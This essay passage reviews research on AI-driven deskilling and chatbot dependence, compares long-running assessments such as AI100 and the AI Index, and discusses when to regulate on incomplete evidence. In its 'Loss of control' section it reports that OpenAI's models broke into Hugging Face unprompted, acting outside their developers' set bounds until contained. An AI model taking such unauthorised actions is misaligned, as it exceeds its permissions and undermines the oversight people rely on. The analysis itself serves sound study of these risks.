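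A longer study in Norway found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The figures below are the share of examinations in which they found any polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) at least 5 millimetres across.

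| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After AI was removed, neither group's rate differed significantly from its rate before AI, so Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting loss or gain.

Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors did their unaided examinations while still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.

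The Norwegian result is evidence against a large permanent loss. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times the earlier odds after adjustment. For the experienced doctors in Norway, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been, with a 95% interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That interval excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate but includes a 20% fall in the odds. The measures also differ, so a doctor who began to miss only very small adenomas would score worse on the Polish measure but the same on the Norwegian one.

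Neither study followed similar doctors who never used AI. This matters most for Norway's less experienced doctors, who on average did their final examinations about two years after their first in the study. They would normally have improved over those years, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues see the same difficulty in a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection rates without AI held steady and doctors who were already good improved faster.

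### A year in cancer care

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) describes a loss of skill as the people affected experienced it. The researchers spent a year with 42 staff of a North American hospital system as it introduced AI software for planning radiation treatment. The participants were 15 doctors, 12 physicists, 8 administrators and 7 dosimetrists, the specialists who work out how radiation should reach a tumour. The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops, and on 52 occasions watched staff think aloud while working.

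They describe a sequence of three stages:

1. In the early months, the harm went unnoticed. Planning became 15% faster and the plans slightly better. But a dosimetrist who used to make three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped at one or two, and a senior doctor said "My intuition is rusting."
2. From about the sixth month, the harm became chronic. By month nine at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower and less skilled at planning by hand. Some staff began to doubt their own judgement when they disagreed with the AI.
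3. Finally, some people questioned what their profession was for. They feared becoming "AI babysitters" whom the hospital could easily replace.

The order is the most useful part for an assessor because it suggests which signs to look for first. A hospital could count the alternative plans staff consider, and might see a change months before anyone's skill declined.

The evidence that skill actually declined is weaker and comes mostly from participants' own reports. Ehsan and colleagues asked a couple of people to make a plan without AI, and it took them longer than it used to, but this informal exercise cannot show how large the loss was. The study also had no comparison group of staff without the software.

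The research itself may have affected what people reported. In a discussion about losing their instincts, participants began to describe near-misses they had never connected with a loss of skill. They may have recognised a real pattern, or the conversation may have led them to reinterpret ordinary mistakes. A timed test of manual planning, given before the software arrived and repeated every few months, would have helped to show which explanation was right.

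A minority found ways to stay in practice. One made at least one plan a week without AI. Another ran a weekly bet in which colleagues guessed the AI's plan before seeing it, and the closest guess won a free coffee. Nobody has tested whether either habit works, but both would be easy to include in a trial.

### Emotional dependence on ChatGPT

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) combined a trial with data from ChatGPT itself. The researchers came from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and the MIT Media Lab. In the trial, 981 people used ChatGPT for 28 days. The researchers varied the tasks they assigned and the version of ChatGPT people used, including text and voice versions. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

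People who used ChatGPT the most tended to report more emotional dependence and less contact with others. People who were lonelier at the start tended to do worse. After Phang and colleagues adjusted for how long people used ChatGPT, using voice was associated with better well-being than using text.

People were randomly assigned a version of ChatGPT but chose how long to use it, so the link with heavy use is only a correlation. If speaking leads people to use ChatGPT for longer, adjusting for time spent may also hide part of any harm from voice. Mitchell and colleagues cite Phang's work as a sign that chatbots can increase loneliness. But everyone in the trial used some version of ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether they would have been less lonely without it.

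Phang and colleagues also ran automatic classifiers over more than 3 million real conversations, without anyone reading them, and surveyed 4,076 users. They followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months. Most people used ChatGPT in fairly neutral or practical ways, but a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional content. An average over all users could therefore hide serious dependence in a few.

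Automatic classifiers can make heavy users look more emotional than they are. When analysing the trial, Phang and colleagues marked a whole conversation as emotional if any message in it triggered the classifier. If, for example, a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of messages, it would flag about 10% of conversations with 10 messages and 63% of those with 100, even if none of them were emotional. Phang and colleagues ran a separate analysis to adjust for this problem.

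### Designing a longer study

How often to test people depends on how fast they are likely to change. Suppose a person's score on a skill test varies by chance between sittings, with a standard deviation of 8 points. For 100 people, the average change between two sittings has a standard error of 8 × √2/√100, or about 1.1 points. If the true loss is 1 point a month, researchers can't detect it after one month but will detect it easily after six.

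More frequent tests would show whether a loss slows down or stops, but every test without AI is also practice. A weekly test would resemble the cancer specialist's weekly plan without AI and might prevent the loss it was meant to measure. Researchers can check for this by testing half the participants every month and the other half only at the start and end. If both halves finish with similar scores, the extra tests probably made little difference.

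A study of skill has to test people without the tool, because a good tool can hide a loss of skill. The timing of that test determines what the researchers learn. Liu and colleagues removed the AI in the middle of a task, which is relevant to sudden failures. Losing the AI may also irritate or distract people, so in the second experiment the researchers gave the comparison group a panel of worked solutions and took that away too. The Polish study tested doctors between days of AI use, and the Norwegian study tested them after they had stopped using it. The first two tests are most relevant to an employer who expects AI to fail occasionally, and the Norwegian test is relevant to a patient whose doctor moves to a hospital without AI.

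Finding a comparison group gets harder as more people use AI. People who still avoid it may be unusual in other ways, and those researchers ask to avoid it may use it anyway. If AI lowers people's scores by 10 points, and everyone in the AI group uses it but so do 60% of the comparison group, the measured difference will be only 4 points.

Even a comparison group that follows the rules can be misleading. Before the Polish centres introduced AI, their doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found them in 25.3% of examinations with AI and 22.4% without it. AI seems to have raised detection by 2.9 points if only the later figures are compared, but even with AI the doctors found fewer adenomas than before its introduction, though this difference was not statistically significant. If using AI made the doctors worse at working without it, the comparison made AI look better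 than it was. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that this partly explains the benefits reported in earlier trials.

Researchers can avoid the problem by randomising whole hospitals, or the dates on which hospitals introduce AI. If one hospital starts in January and another in July, the second provides a comparison for six months. If nobody is willing to go without AI, researchers can instead randomise which version people use, such as a chatbot that gives hints or one that gives answers. This shows which version is better, but not whether people would be better off with neither.

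Budzyń and colleagues recommend crossover trials, in which each doctor works both with and without AI, in random order. This design removes the effect of differences between doctors, but a skill lost in the first period may still be missing in the second. Doctors who started with AI would then do badly in both periods, making the two look misleadingly alike. A long break between the periods would help, as would analysing the first period separately.

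### When the model changes, and when users differ

Companies update chatbots often, so a year-long study may cover several different products. If participants become more dependent in month seven, the cause could be seven months of use or a new model. To tell which, researchers could record the model version in every session and recruit people at different times. People who join in January reach their seventh month in July, when those who join in April are in their fourth. A new model is the more likely cause if dependence jumps in July for both groups, and length of use is more likely if it jumps in each group's own seventh month.

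Some companies may agree to keep an old version running for the study. This makes the results easier to interpret but less relevant to other users, who will have moved to the new one. Researchers can also change the product themselves. During their year at the hospital, Ehsan and colleagues added a feature to reduce overreliance, which showed who had made each planning decision, when and why. It may have helped the staff, but their later experience reflects the feature as well as the original software.

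Comparing heavy users with light users can make chatbots look harmful when they aren't. In a made-up group of 1,000 people, 200 are lonely before they use a chatbot. Half the lonely people become heavy users, compared with one in eight of the other 800.

| | Lonely | Not lonely | Share lonely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Light users | 100 | 700 | 12.5% |

Heavy users of a chatbot could be four times as likely to be lonely even if the chatbot has affected nobody, if they were already lonelier before they used it. Researchers could check for this by surveying people at the start, and could then compare how much each person changed. That comparison could still mislead, because some people might have become lonelier for another reason, such as a bereavement, that also led them to the chatbot.

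### People who leave

A study that starts with 1,000 people and loses 5% of its remaining participants each month has about 540 left after a year (1,000 × 0.95¹²) and 292 after two years. The drop to 540 makes the margin of error about 36% wider. Researchers can avoid this by recruiting about 1,850 people at the start, so that about 1,000 remain after a year.

Recruiting more people does not help if those who leave differ from those who stay. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 participants lose 20 points of skill early in the study and the other 700 lose none, for an average loss of 6 points. Each of the three studies below loses about 460 people in a year.

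| Who leaves faster | Harmed people left | Unharmed people left | Average loss among those left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither group (both 5% a month) | 162 | 378 | 6.0 points |
| The harmed (10% a month, against 3.5%) | 85 | 456 | 3.1 points |
| The unharmed (6.7% a month, against 2%) | 235 | 305 | 8.7 points |

If the people who were harmed leave first, perhaps because the tests upset them, the study finds about half the true loss. If people who have become dependent on a chatbot stay while others get bored and leave, the study overestimates the loss. Researchers can't tell which of these has happened from the number of people who leave.

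Researchers can calculate how far off their estimate might be. In the second row, 541 people remain, with an average loss of 3.1 points. If none of the 459 who left had lost any skill, the average loss for all 1,000 would be 1.7 points. If each had lost 20 points, it would be 10.9. This range assumes that nobody who left gained skill or lost more than 20 points, and it is too wide to be of much use.

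A better method is to randomly choose 50 of the 459 people who left and pay them well to take one last test. In this example, researchers would find an average loss of about 9.4 points. Weighting the average losses of those who stayed and those who left by group size gives 0.541 × 3.1 + 0.459 × 9.4, or about 6, which is the correct answer. The method fails if only the healthier leavers agree to come back.

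Ethical rules can cause the same bias. Researchers studying emotional dependence should withdraw a participant who becomes seriously unwell, but this removes the people with the worst outcomes from the final results. The researchers should therefore count such a withdrawal as an outcome.

### From weeks to years

The studies in this table differ greatly in how long they observed people.

| Study | Time observed | Compared with | Result |
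|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | About 15 minutes | People without AI, chosen by chance | Fewer problems solved without AI |
| Phang and colleagues, trial | 28 days | Other versions of ChatGPT | Heavy users more dependent |
| Budzyń and colleagues | 6 months, about half of it after AI arrived | The same doctors earlier | Lower detection without AI |
| Ehsan and colleagues | 12 months | Participants' own memories | Reported loss of skill and confidence |
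| Pedersen and colleagues | On average 1 to 2 years from first examinations to last phase | The same doctors earlier | No lasting change |

The studies that best establish causes are the shortest. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, so they don't know whether the effect lasted until the next day. They suggest two plausible ways it could grow, though a single session cannot test either. People who get used to instant answers may find unaided work increasingly slow and tiring, and so use AI more. People who rarely work alone may also never learn what they are capable of.

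As with the made-up writing tool, early results fit both a loss that keeps growing and one that stops growing. Researchers could begin to tell which is happening by testing the same people again the next day and repeating the sessions for a month.

The trial of emotional dependence lasted four weeks, and the other chatbot trials that Mitchell and colleagues describe lasted between three and twelve weeks. Trials this short can show early changes in how people feel about a chatbot, but not whether a teenager who confides in one will have fewer friends at 25, or whether someone's political views will drift over a decade. The Polish study likewise supports a concern about the first few months of using AI, and the year-long study in cancer care gives reasons to test for a slower decline. The only results here that extend beyond a year concern doctors looking for growths in the bowel. They are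 mildly reassuring about that skill but a poor guide to what happens to people who use AI to write, study or find company.

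## Repeating the whole assessment at fixed intervals

A study of colonoscopies or of chatbot users covers one effect of AI. To judge whether AI as a whole is doing more good or harm than it did five years ago, someone has to combine many such results, then repeat the assessment later in a form that readers can compare with the first. The most ambitious plan for this is the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which Stanford University agreed in 2014 to host for at least a century. Its panels have written three reports so far.

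### From a one-year panel to a hundred-year study

AI100 grew out of a panel on AI's long-term future that met in 2008 and 2009. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research commissioned the panel while president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. One group studied near-term opportunities and concerns, another more speculative long-term outcomes, and a third legal and ethical problems. The panel held its final meeting in February 2009 at Asilomar, California. Its members were optimistic overall about what AI would do for people.

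Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, explained that many of the panel's questions were too hard to address in a single setting. He proposed a permanent programme with these parts:

- A standing committee with rotating members oversees the project and can set the direction of each study.
- Every five years the committee recruits a study panel, which works for a year and then publishes its assessment and recommendations.
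- A digital archive at Stanford gives the public access to the reports, deliberations and related materials.
- The committee can call special studies between the five-yearly reports. This provision is missing from Horvitz's memo as AI100 now publishes it.

The memo offers only a sample of topics and does not include the standing questions. AI100 now describes its mission as assessing AI "not as a snapshot". The 12 standing questions cover AI's advances, opportunities, dangers and effects on society, according to *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026).

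The standing committee sets the questions and a separate panel answers them. A panel with bad news to report about its own field therefore could not quietly replace an awkward question with an easier one, although the committee still could.

### What the 2014 memo anticipated

Horvitz's memo lists 18 topics, and several now look far-sighted. He described malicious software that would work across a person's devices and accounts, run experiments to improve its skills and then carry out financial attacks in secret. The AAAI panel had warned of such "criminal AI" in 2009. He also asked what would happen to democracy if people trained AI systems to change how others vote, and whether a system that sounds human on the phone should have to disclose that it is automated. According to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026), AI100's third panel reported that criminals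 use cloned voices for fraud and extortion and that people had used fake videos to influence elections.

However, Horvitz mostly asked questions, which is easier than making predictions. A list of 18 broad topics, from privacy to the philosophy of mind, is likely to include some that later become important. The memo doesn't rank the topics by urgency, so a government reading it in 2014 would not have known whether to prepare first for criminal AI or for job losses.

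Horvitz made one judgement about the overall balance, writing that delays in putting valuable AI to use would "likely continue to outweigh concerns that some have voiced". He was thinking partly of healthcare, where he believed slow adoption was causing unnecessary deaths. Testing this judgement would require estimates of both the benefits lost to delay and the harms from AI.

Suppose a diagnostic program would save 200 lives a year, but hospitals adopt it five years late, so 1,000 people die whom it would have saved. If AI also carries a 0.1% chance of an accident that would kill 2 million people, the expected loss is 2,000 lives, and the risk of an accident outweighs the delay. If the chance is 0.01%, the expected loss is 200 lives, and the delay matters more. Horvitz's judgement therefore depends partly on the probability of rare disasters, which forecasters cannot estimate well.

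### Three panels

Barbara Grosz of Harvard was the standing committee's first chair, and Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin chaired the first panel, which had 17 members. In *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence*, Grosz and Stone (2018) recall that the committee expected to spend several years shaping the project, but AI was entering daily life too quickly for that. They admit that the rush made the panel less diverse in geography and expertise than they had wanted.

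The panel published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* in September 2016. It covered eight areas of life in North American cities, including transport, healthcare, education and work. For each one, the panel reviewed what AI had changed over the previous 15 years and then looked ahead to the next 15.

The second report, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms*, followed in September 2021. The third, *AI Goes Mainstream*, came out on 10 November 2026. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired its 12-member panel, which had a wider geographical reach. According to idw's *AI100 Langzeitstudie untersucht, wie sich KI entwickelt hat* (2026), three of the panel's members work in Germany.

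The third panel compared developments since 2021 with the 2021 panel's assessments. The 2016 report is harder to compare with the other two because its panel had a different task. After 12 years, AI100 therefore has only one pair of reports designed for comparison. Readers can still follow particular subjects through all three reports if they allow for changes in scope and definitions.

### General-purpose AI

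The first panel wrote that AI systems are specialised and that each application needs years of focused research. In 2018 Grosz and Stone wrote just as firmly that "general purpose AI" capability "remains science fiction". By this they meant an ability that engineers could add to any device to make it more intelligent. They warned readers not to assume that software able to drive a car can also fold laundry.

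OpenAI released ChatGPT 14 months after the second report came out in 2021. According to Infobae, the 2026 panel acknowledges that the 2021 report did not predict it. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Wooldridge saying that since 2021 powerful general-purpose tools have gone from "a point of speculation to an everyday reality".

Grosz and Stone were describing AI in 2018 and did not predict when general-purpose AI would arrive. Their description was reasonable at the time. But the first panel was looking ahead to 2030, and its focus on specialised systems left readers poorly prepared for a single model that writes letters, translates and programs. Developers working with text and code no longer need years of separate research for each application.

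The example of driving and folding laundry is less dated, because AI has made less progress with physical tasks. It also shows why the reports are hard to compare. Grosz and Stone were discussing an intelligence that would work in any device, while Wooldridge was discussing tools that millions of people use. A panel could report that general-purpose AI had arrived or had not, depending on which meaning it chose. The standing committee could avoid this by asking each panel to answer using the previous panel's definition as well as its own.

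### Military use

Horvitz included warfare in his 2014 memo and noted that weapon systems had used AI for decades, for example in navigation and targeting. But the first panel focused on cities, so it left out military AI. Grosz and Stone wrote that the standing committee recognised the subject's importance and expected later panels to consider it.

The 2026 panel concludes that military AI has gone from "a hypothetical point of speculation to a transformative force in active conflicts". According to Infobae, the panel also reports that lethal strikes have already taken place in active conflicts without a person taking part in the decision, and calls for new rules of combat.

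The word "hypothetical" is hard to reconcile with Horvitz's remark about decades of use. The panel may have meant newer systems that choose their own targets, in which case the two statements could both be true. A chapter on military AI in the 2016 report would have helped settle this by recording which weapons used AI at the time and which decisions people still made. Everyone involved knew that the subject mattered, but the report had no such chapter, so later panels lacked a baseline.

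### Loss of control

In the 2014 memo, Horvitz treated loss of control as an open question. He asked whether superintelligent machines could threaten humanity, how this might happen, and what people could do beforehand. He mentioned both a slow, insidious path and a fast one. He also thought research might calm people's fears by showing that such outcomes were infeasible, and he worried that premature anxiety could slow valuable work.

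The first panel wanted to replace ideas from science fiction with a realistic picture of AI. It gave little weight to positions it considered too optimistic or too pessimistic. Its members included Oren Etzioni, who disputed Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI.

Ten years later, the third panel says that risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging". Infobae connects this with the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models carried out without anyone ordering it. The incident was a limited loss of control, since the models acted outside the bounds their developers had set, but OpenAI contained them once it discovered what they were doing. It does not show that people could lose control permanently, the outcome Horvitz described.

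The change from 2016 to 2026 partly reflects what each panel was willing to discuss. AI systems have certainly become more capable of escaping a test, but some researchers already took loss of control seriously in 2016, and the first panel chose to give extreme views little space. A reader who had only the two reports might conclude that the danger had appeared suddenly.

### Driverless cars and other projections

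The first panel projected that driverless transport may "soon be commonplace", as Grosz and Stone put it. That has not come true in the ordinary sense of "commonplace". By 2026, passengers in several cities could hail a driverless car, but the great majority of car journeys still had a human driver.

The panel could reply that its report covered the years up to 2030, or that a service in several cities counts as commonplace. Both replies are possible because the projection gave no date for "soon" and no number for "commonplace". The panel could instead have written, for example, that by the end of 2025 at least one in 20 car journeys in ten North American cities would have no human driver. Anyone could then have marked the projection wrong in January 2026.

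Other projections have held up better. The panel expected home robots to remain limited to narrow jobs such as vacuuming. It also expected AI to replace tasks rather than whole jobs in the near term, which fits the lack of widespread job losses so far, although hiring of young workers in exposed occupations has fallen. But the panel was too optimistic about cars and did not expect general-purpose language models, so knowing that a panel was wrong about one technology does little to help predict the direction of its error about another.

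Two of the third panel's predictions are sensible but will be hard for the fourth panel to score in 2031, because neither identifies an event that would prove it wrong. "This report will be out of date by the time you read it," the third panel warns, in a line that Constantin quotes. It also expects the next five years to surprise people as much as the last five if the pace continues.

### The yearly AI Index

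AI100 soon added a more frequent report, the AI Index, to its five-yearly ones. The first edition came out in December 2017 and was meant to track the amount of activity in AI, technical progress and effects on society. Its steering committee included the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. The Index is now an independent project at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), and its 2026 edition is the ninth.

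Early editions of the index set baselines for later ones. Lab Manager's *Survey of AI Trends Finds Advances in Working with Human Languages* reports that the second edition took a first measure of diversity among people working in AI so that its editors could track the figures over time. The index repeats the same measurements, whereas AI100 asks new panels the same questions, so the index is better for finding when a trend began or changed direction.

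For example, the 2026 panel reports that developing a leading AI model cost about $5 million in 2021 and that training one now costs nearly $500 million. Costs could have grown steadily by about 2.5 times a year (2.5⁵ ≈ 98), or jumped a hundredfold in 2023 and stayed flat before and after. A yearly series would show which happened and whether the two figures measure the same thing, since development costs can include much more than training.

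A panel is more useful than an index for interpreting numbers. The FBI puts American losses from internet crime in 2025 at almost $21 billion, 26% more than the year before, and the AI100 panel attributes much of the increase to AI. An index can report the total every year, but somebody has to examine how criminals committed the frauds to judge how much AI contributed.

The two Stanford projects also appear to disagree about AI's progress, but their claims are compatible. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) describes AI capability as accelerating and "not plateauing". The AI100 panel says that scaling, or building systems with ever more data and computing power, is running into limits. Scaling is only one way to improve AI systems, however, and the panel expects developers to rely more on better algorithms and on giving models more time to reason.

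Repeated measurements can also become less informative. Stanford HAI reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, rose from 60% to near 100% in a single year. OpenAI's audit of the test in February 2026 found that leading models had been trained on some of its problems. An index that kept the test would soon level off near the maximum score, whether or not AI was still improving. If it switched to a harder test, it would need to include older models' results on that test too, as METR did.

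### A review that governments commissioned

The *International AI Safety Report* follows a third design. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, leads a large group of independent experts who summarise evidence for policymakers without recommending particular policies. Countries and international organisations nominate a panel of advisers who comment on drafts. Each edition is limited to general-purpose AI and covers what it can do, what risks it poses and how people can manage those risks.

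Even a yearly report can be out of date before it is published. The experts finished writing the first full edition in early December 2024. Later that month OpenAI announced much better test results from its new model o3, so Bengio had to add a note before publication in January 2025. The project's leaders began issuing shorter interim updates in October 2025.

| | AI100 | AI Index | International AI Safety Report |
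|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | A new panel, which a standing committee recruits | A research team under a steering committee | Independent experts, with advisers whom governments nominate |
| How often | Every five years | Every year | Every year, with shorter updates between |
| What stays the same | 12 standing questions | Many of the measurements | A focus on general-purpose AI and three broad questions |
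| Main strength | Judges how different effects fit together | Shows when a trend changes | Gives governments a recent summary of evidence on risks |
| Main weakness | Long gaps between reports | Cannot include effects that nobody measures | Says less about benefits and specialised systems |

The *International AI Safety Report* would be most useful to a government choosing safety rules this year. An economist who wanted to know when investment began to rise would use the index. AI100's reports are most useful for questions about slower changes, such as whether people have gained or lost influence over how AI develops. The 2026 panel concludes that billions of people feel AI's effects but have had little say in it, a conclusion that no single data series could have established.

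### Fixed questions and new subjects

If a panel changes its questions every time, readers cannot tell whether AI has changed or only the panel's interests. But a panel that always asks the same questions may overlook subjects nobody had thought of when the questions were written. Broad questions reduce this risk. For example, a standing question about AI's dangers lets a panel discuss cloned voices in one report and attacks by AI agents in the next.

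But broad questions make it harder to compare assessments. Suppose one panel names bias, privacy and job losses as the main dangers, and the next names cyberattacks, weapons and fake videos. Readers can't tell whether the first three dangers shrank or just grew more slowly than the new ones. The second panel could begin with a short verdict on each danger the first one named before adding its own.

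Horvitz's memo includes two questions that could help a panel find missing subjects: "What might surprise us on the technical front?" and how well people have predicted advances in AI before. To answer both, a panel would have to examine what its predecessor left out as well as what it got wrong. Each panel would also have to read the old predictions closely to answer the second.

### Five years or one

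AI100's first full report after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 came out four years later. When reports are five years apart, the average delay between a development and the next report is two and a half years, compared with six months for yearly reports. METR's recent estimates suggest that the length of task AI can do doubles about every four months. At that rate, it grows about 180-fold in two and a half years (7.5 doublings), but less than threefold in six months (1.5 doublings). The actual delays are longer because experts need time to write the reports.

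The main benefit of a longer interval is practical. Experts willing to spend a year on an assessment once may refuse to do so every year, and a panel that meets rarely is under less pressure to comment on the latest product launch. A longer interval has no statistical advantage, since anyone with yearly results can also compare results five years apart.

Yearly reports can also miss a slow change if they compare each year only with the one before. Suppose a yearly test of students' unaided writing has a margin of error of 3 points, and the average score falls by 2 points a year. The margin of error for the difference between two tests is 3 × √2, or about 4.2 points, so five year-to-year comparisons in a row would show no significant change, even though the score had fallen by 10 points in total. Yearly reports should therefore also compare each result with the first one.

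Horvitz's original plan combined deep reports every five years with special studies in between when needed. Together with yearly data from the index, which AI100 added later, this is a good compromise. But somebody has to decide which events are important enough for a special study. The standing committee could set a rule for this in advance, for instance by promising a special study within six months of a new AI product reaching 100 million users.

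### Who sits on the panel

Panels of AI researchers understand the technology, but they may share assumptions that outsiders would question. Stanford HAI describes AI100's standing committee as "AI insiders around the world". The committee's members now come from sociology, ethics and economics as well as computer science. This should help, though a sociologist who has built a career on studying AI is also an insider in some ways.

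The 2026 panel cites Pew Research Center figures showing that 56% of experts expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. A panel of insiders could therefore agree completely and still hold a view that most people reject, though the gap does not show which group is right.

The same people also tend to reappear. Julie Shah sat on the first and second panels, and Toby Walsh on the second and third, according to the panels' membership lists, including the one in Smith (2021), *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) 2021 report released*. Brynjolfsson sat on the first panel, helped to start the AI Index and led the payroll study behind the 2026 panel's main figure on young workers. He is a leading expert on the subject, and the 2026 panel also cited Danish research that found no effect on earnings or hours.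 But if three assessments rely on overlapping groups, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

Replacing everyone would create a different problem, because a new panel may judge the same evidence more harshly. Suppose, with made-up scores, that the 2021 panel had rated the danger from AI at 4 out of 10 and the 2026 panel rated it at 7. The new panel then rates the 2021 evidence at 6. Of the three-point rise, two points come from the change of judges and one from the change in AI. Rescoring old evidence is an imperfect check, since the new panel knows what happened after 2021 and may see warnings that were not obvious then. A few members who serve on both panels could help explain how the standards had changed.

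### Agreement and disagreement

There are good reasons to seek consensus. Grosz and Stone quote the philosopher James Moor's view that people in ethical arguments usually agree about values and disagree about facts. If that is true, a factual statement that many experts accept can settle part of a political dispute. A minister can also use such a statement more easily than 12 separate opinions.

A consensus can hide information that a government needs. In a made-up panel of 12, nine members put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control by 2050 at 1%, and three put it at 30%. The median is 1% and the average is about 8%. Reporting that the panel considers a catastrophe unlikely would be accurate, but it would hide that a quarter of the members see a serious danger. Publishing all 12 estimates would show this disagreement and take only one line.

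The 2026 report may contain a disagreement of this kind. The panel writes that "AI is not yet paying its way" and finds no impact in economic statistics, but Infobae points out that another chapter treats American productivity in 2025 as an early sign of one. The members may have disagreed, or different people may have written the chapters without comparing them. An archive that included the panel's deliberations, as Horvitz proposed, would let readers find out which.

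### A checklist for a comparable series

Someone starting a new series, for example on AI in a country's schools, could use the following steps.

1. Choose a small set of questions and define the important words in them. If a definition has to change, answer under both versions once.
2. Ask one open question about what the list leaves out, and put it to people outside the field as well as experts.
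3. When a subject is out of scope, record a few basic facts about it anyway, so that a later panel has a baseline.
4. Give every prediction a date, a probability and a result that would prove it wrong.
5. Begin each report by scoring the previous one's predictions, and give the job to people who did not write them.
6. Keep some members from the previous panel, and have new members reassess a sample of its evidence.
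7. Publish the spread of opinion wherever members disagree about something that would affect a decision.
8. Compare each result with the first report as well as the latest one.
9. Set the interval by how fast the subject changes, and name the events that would require an earlier update.

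## Deciding when to act on incomplete evidence

A government that repeats its assessments still has to decide each time whether the evidence justifies acting. It may restrict something harmless or fail to act on a real danger, and these mistakes rarely do equal harm.

### The case for acting early

*Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001), a European Environment Agency collection of case studies, includes the history of asbestos, a mineral fibre that builders valued because it does not burn. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was harming workers. Britain did not require factories to control the dust until 1931, and then only in part of the industry. In 1960 researchers in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer that usually appears decades after someone breathes in the fibres. Britain banned asbestos in 1999.

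People kept dying of mesothelioma long after their exposure to asbestos ended. By then builders had put it into schools, ships and homes, where removing it is expensive and can release more dust. The agency cites a Dutch estimate that banning asbestos in 1965, when the link to mesothelioma was plausible but unproven, would have spared the Netherlands about 34,000 victims and €19 billion compared with its ban in 1993.

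When a harm is delayed, a regulator can see only a fraction of the cases already caused. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a product harms 1,000 people a year and each falls ill ten years later. A regulator who bans it the day the first person falls ill will still see about 10,000 cases.

Similar reasons favor acting early on AI. A company can't recall published model weights, and employees who have lost a skill may need months to recover it. Danger can also arrive before preparations are finished, since OpenAI's two cyber levels came only about seven months apart.

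The agency mostly chose cases in which the warning had been right, which makes early action look better than it would in a random sample. Its 2013 second volume partly addressed this by reviewing 88 supposed false alarms. The reviewers judged only four to be clear cases of needless regulation, and many of the others were real dangers or remained unsettled. But the count can easily miss useful products that companies never developed because of a rule.

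### The case for waiting

If a danger turns out not to exist, restrictions do harm without any benefit. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) gives the example of stem-cell research, in which the United States fell behind after a 2001 moratorium. It also gives an example of the opposite mistake, the two decades in which governments did little about harms from social media.

A rule may also target the wrong danger. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software, fearing that criminals would use it to hide their messages. It proposed requiring a back door for officials, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, recounts that court rulings and government decisions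 later undid the restrictions, and that encryption became the foundation of online banking and shopping. If the restrictions had lasted, they might have left people more exposed to theft.

Rules written early tend to preserve the categories of their time. Chesterman notes that an American computer fraud law from 1984, read literally, threatened people with jail for sharing a password with a spouse. Similarly, a law that classifies all AI in insurance as "high-risk" puts refusing a claim in the same category as reading the text on a scanned form.

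Waiting is most attractive when it will soon produce better evidence. If a trial due to finish in six months will show whether a restriction is necessary, and little can go wrong in the meantime, a government loses little by waiting for it. This argument fails if nobody is running the trial. Britain introduced its first asbestos dust rules 33 years after Deane's warning, and waiting did not by itself produce that decision.

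### Slow diffusion or too little time

How long a government can safely wait depends partly on how fast AI will change society. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor predict that the largest economic effects will take decades. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which also transformed society. They distinguish four stages: inventing a method, building products with it, adoption of those products by individuals and firms, and wider diffusion, which may require new laws and new ways of organising work. Different things limit the speed of each stage, so a sudden improvement in what models can do need not change society as suddenly.

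Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. Electric motors had little effect on productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

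They conclude that governments should favour *resilience*, the capacity to limit damage and recover from it, over restrictions on who may build or obtain powerful AI. They think these restrictions would be hard to enforce, because the knowledge needed to build models is already widespread. They also think restrictions could make society more fragile, because if many products depend on a few permitted models, one flaw could affect them all.

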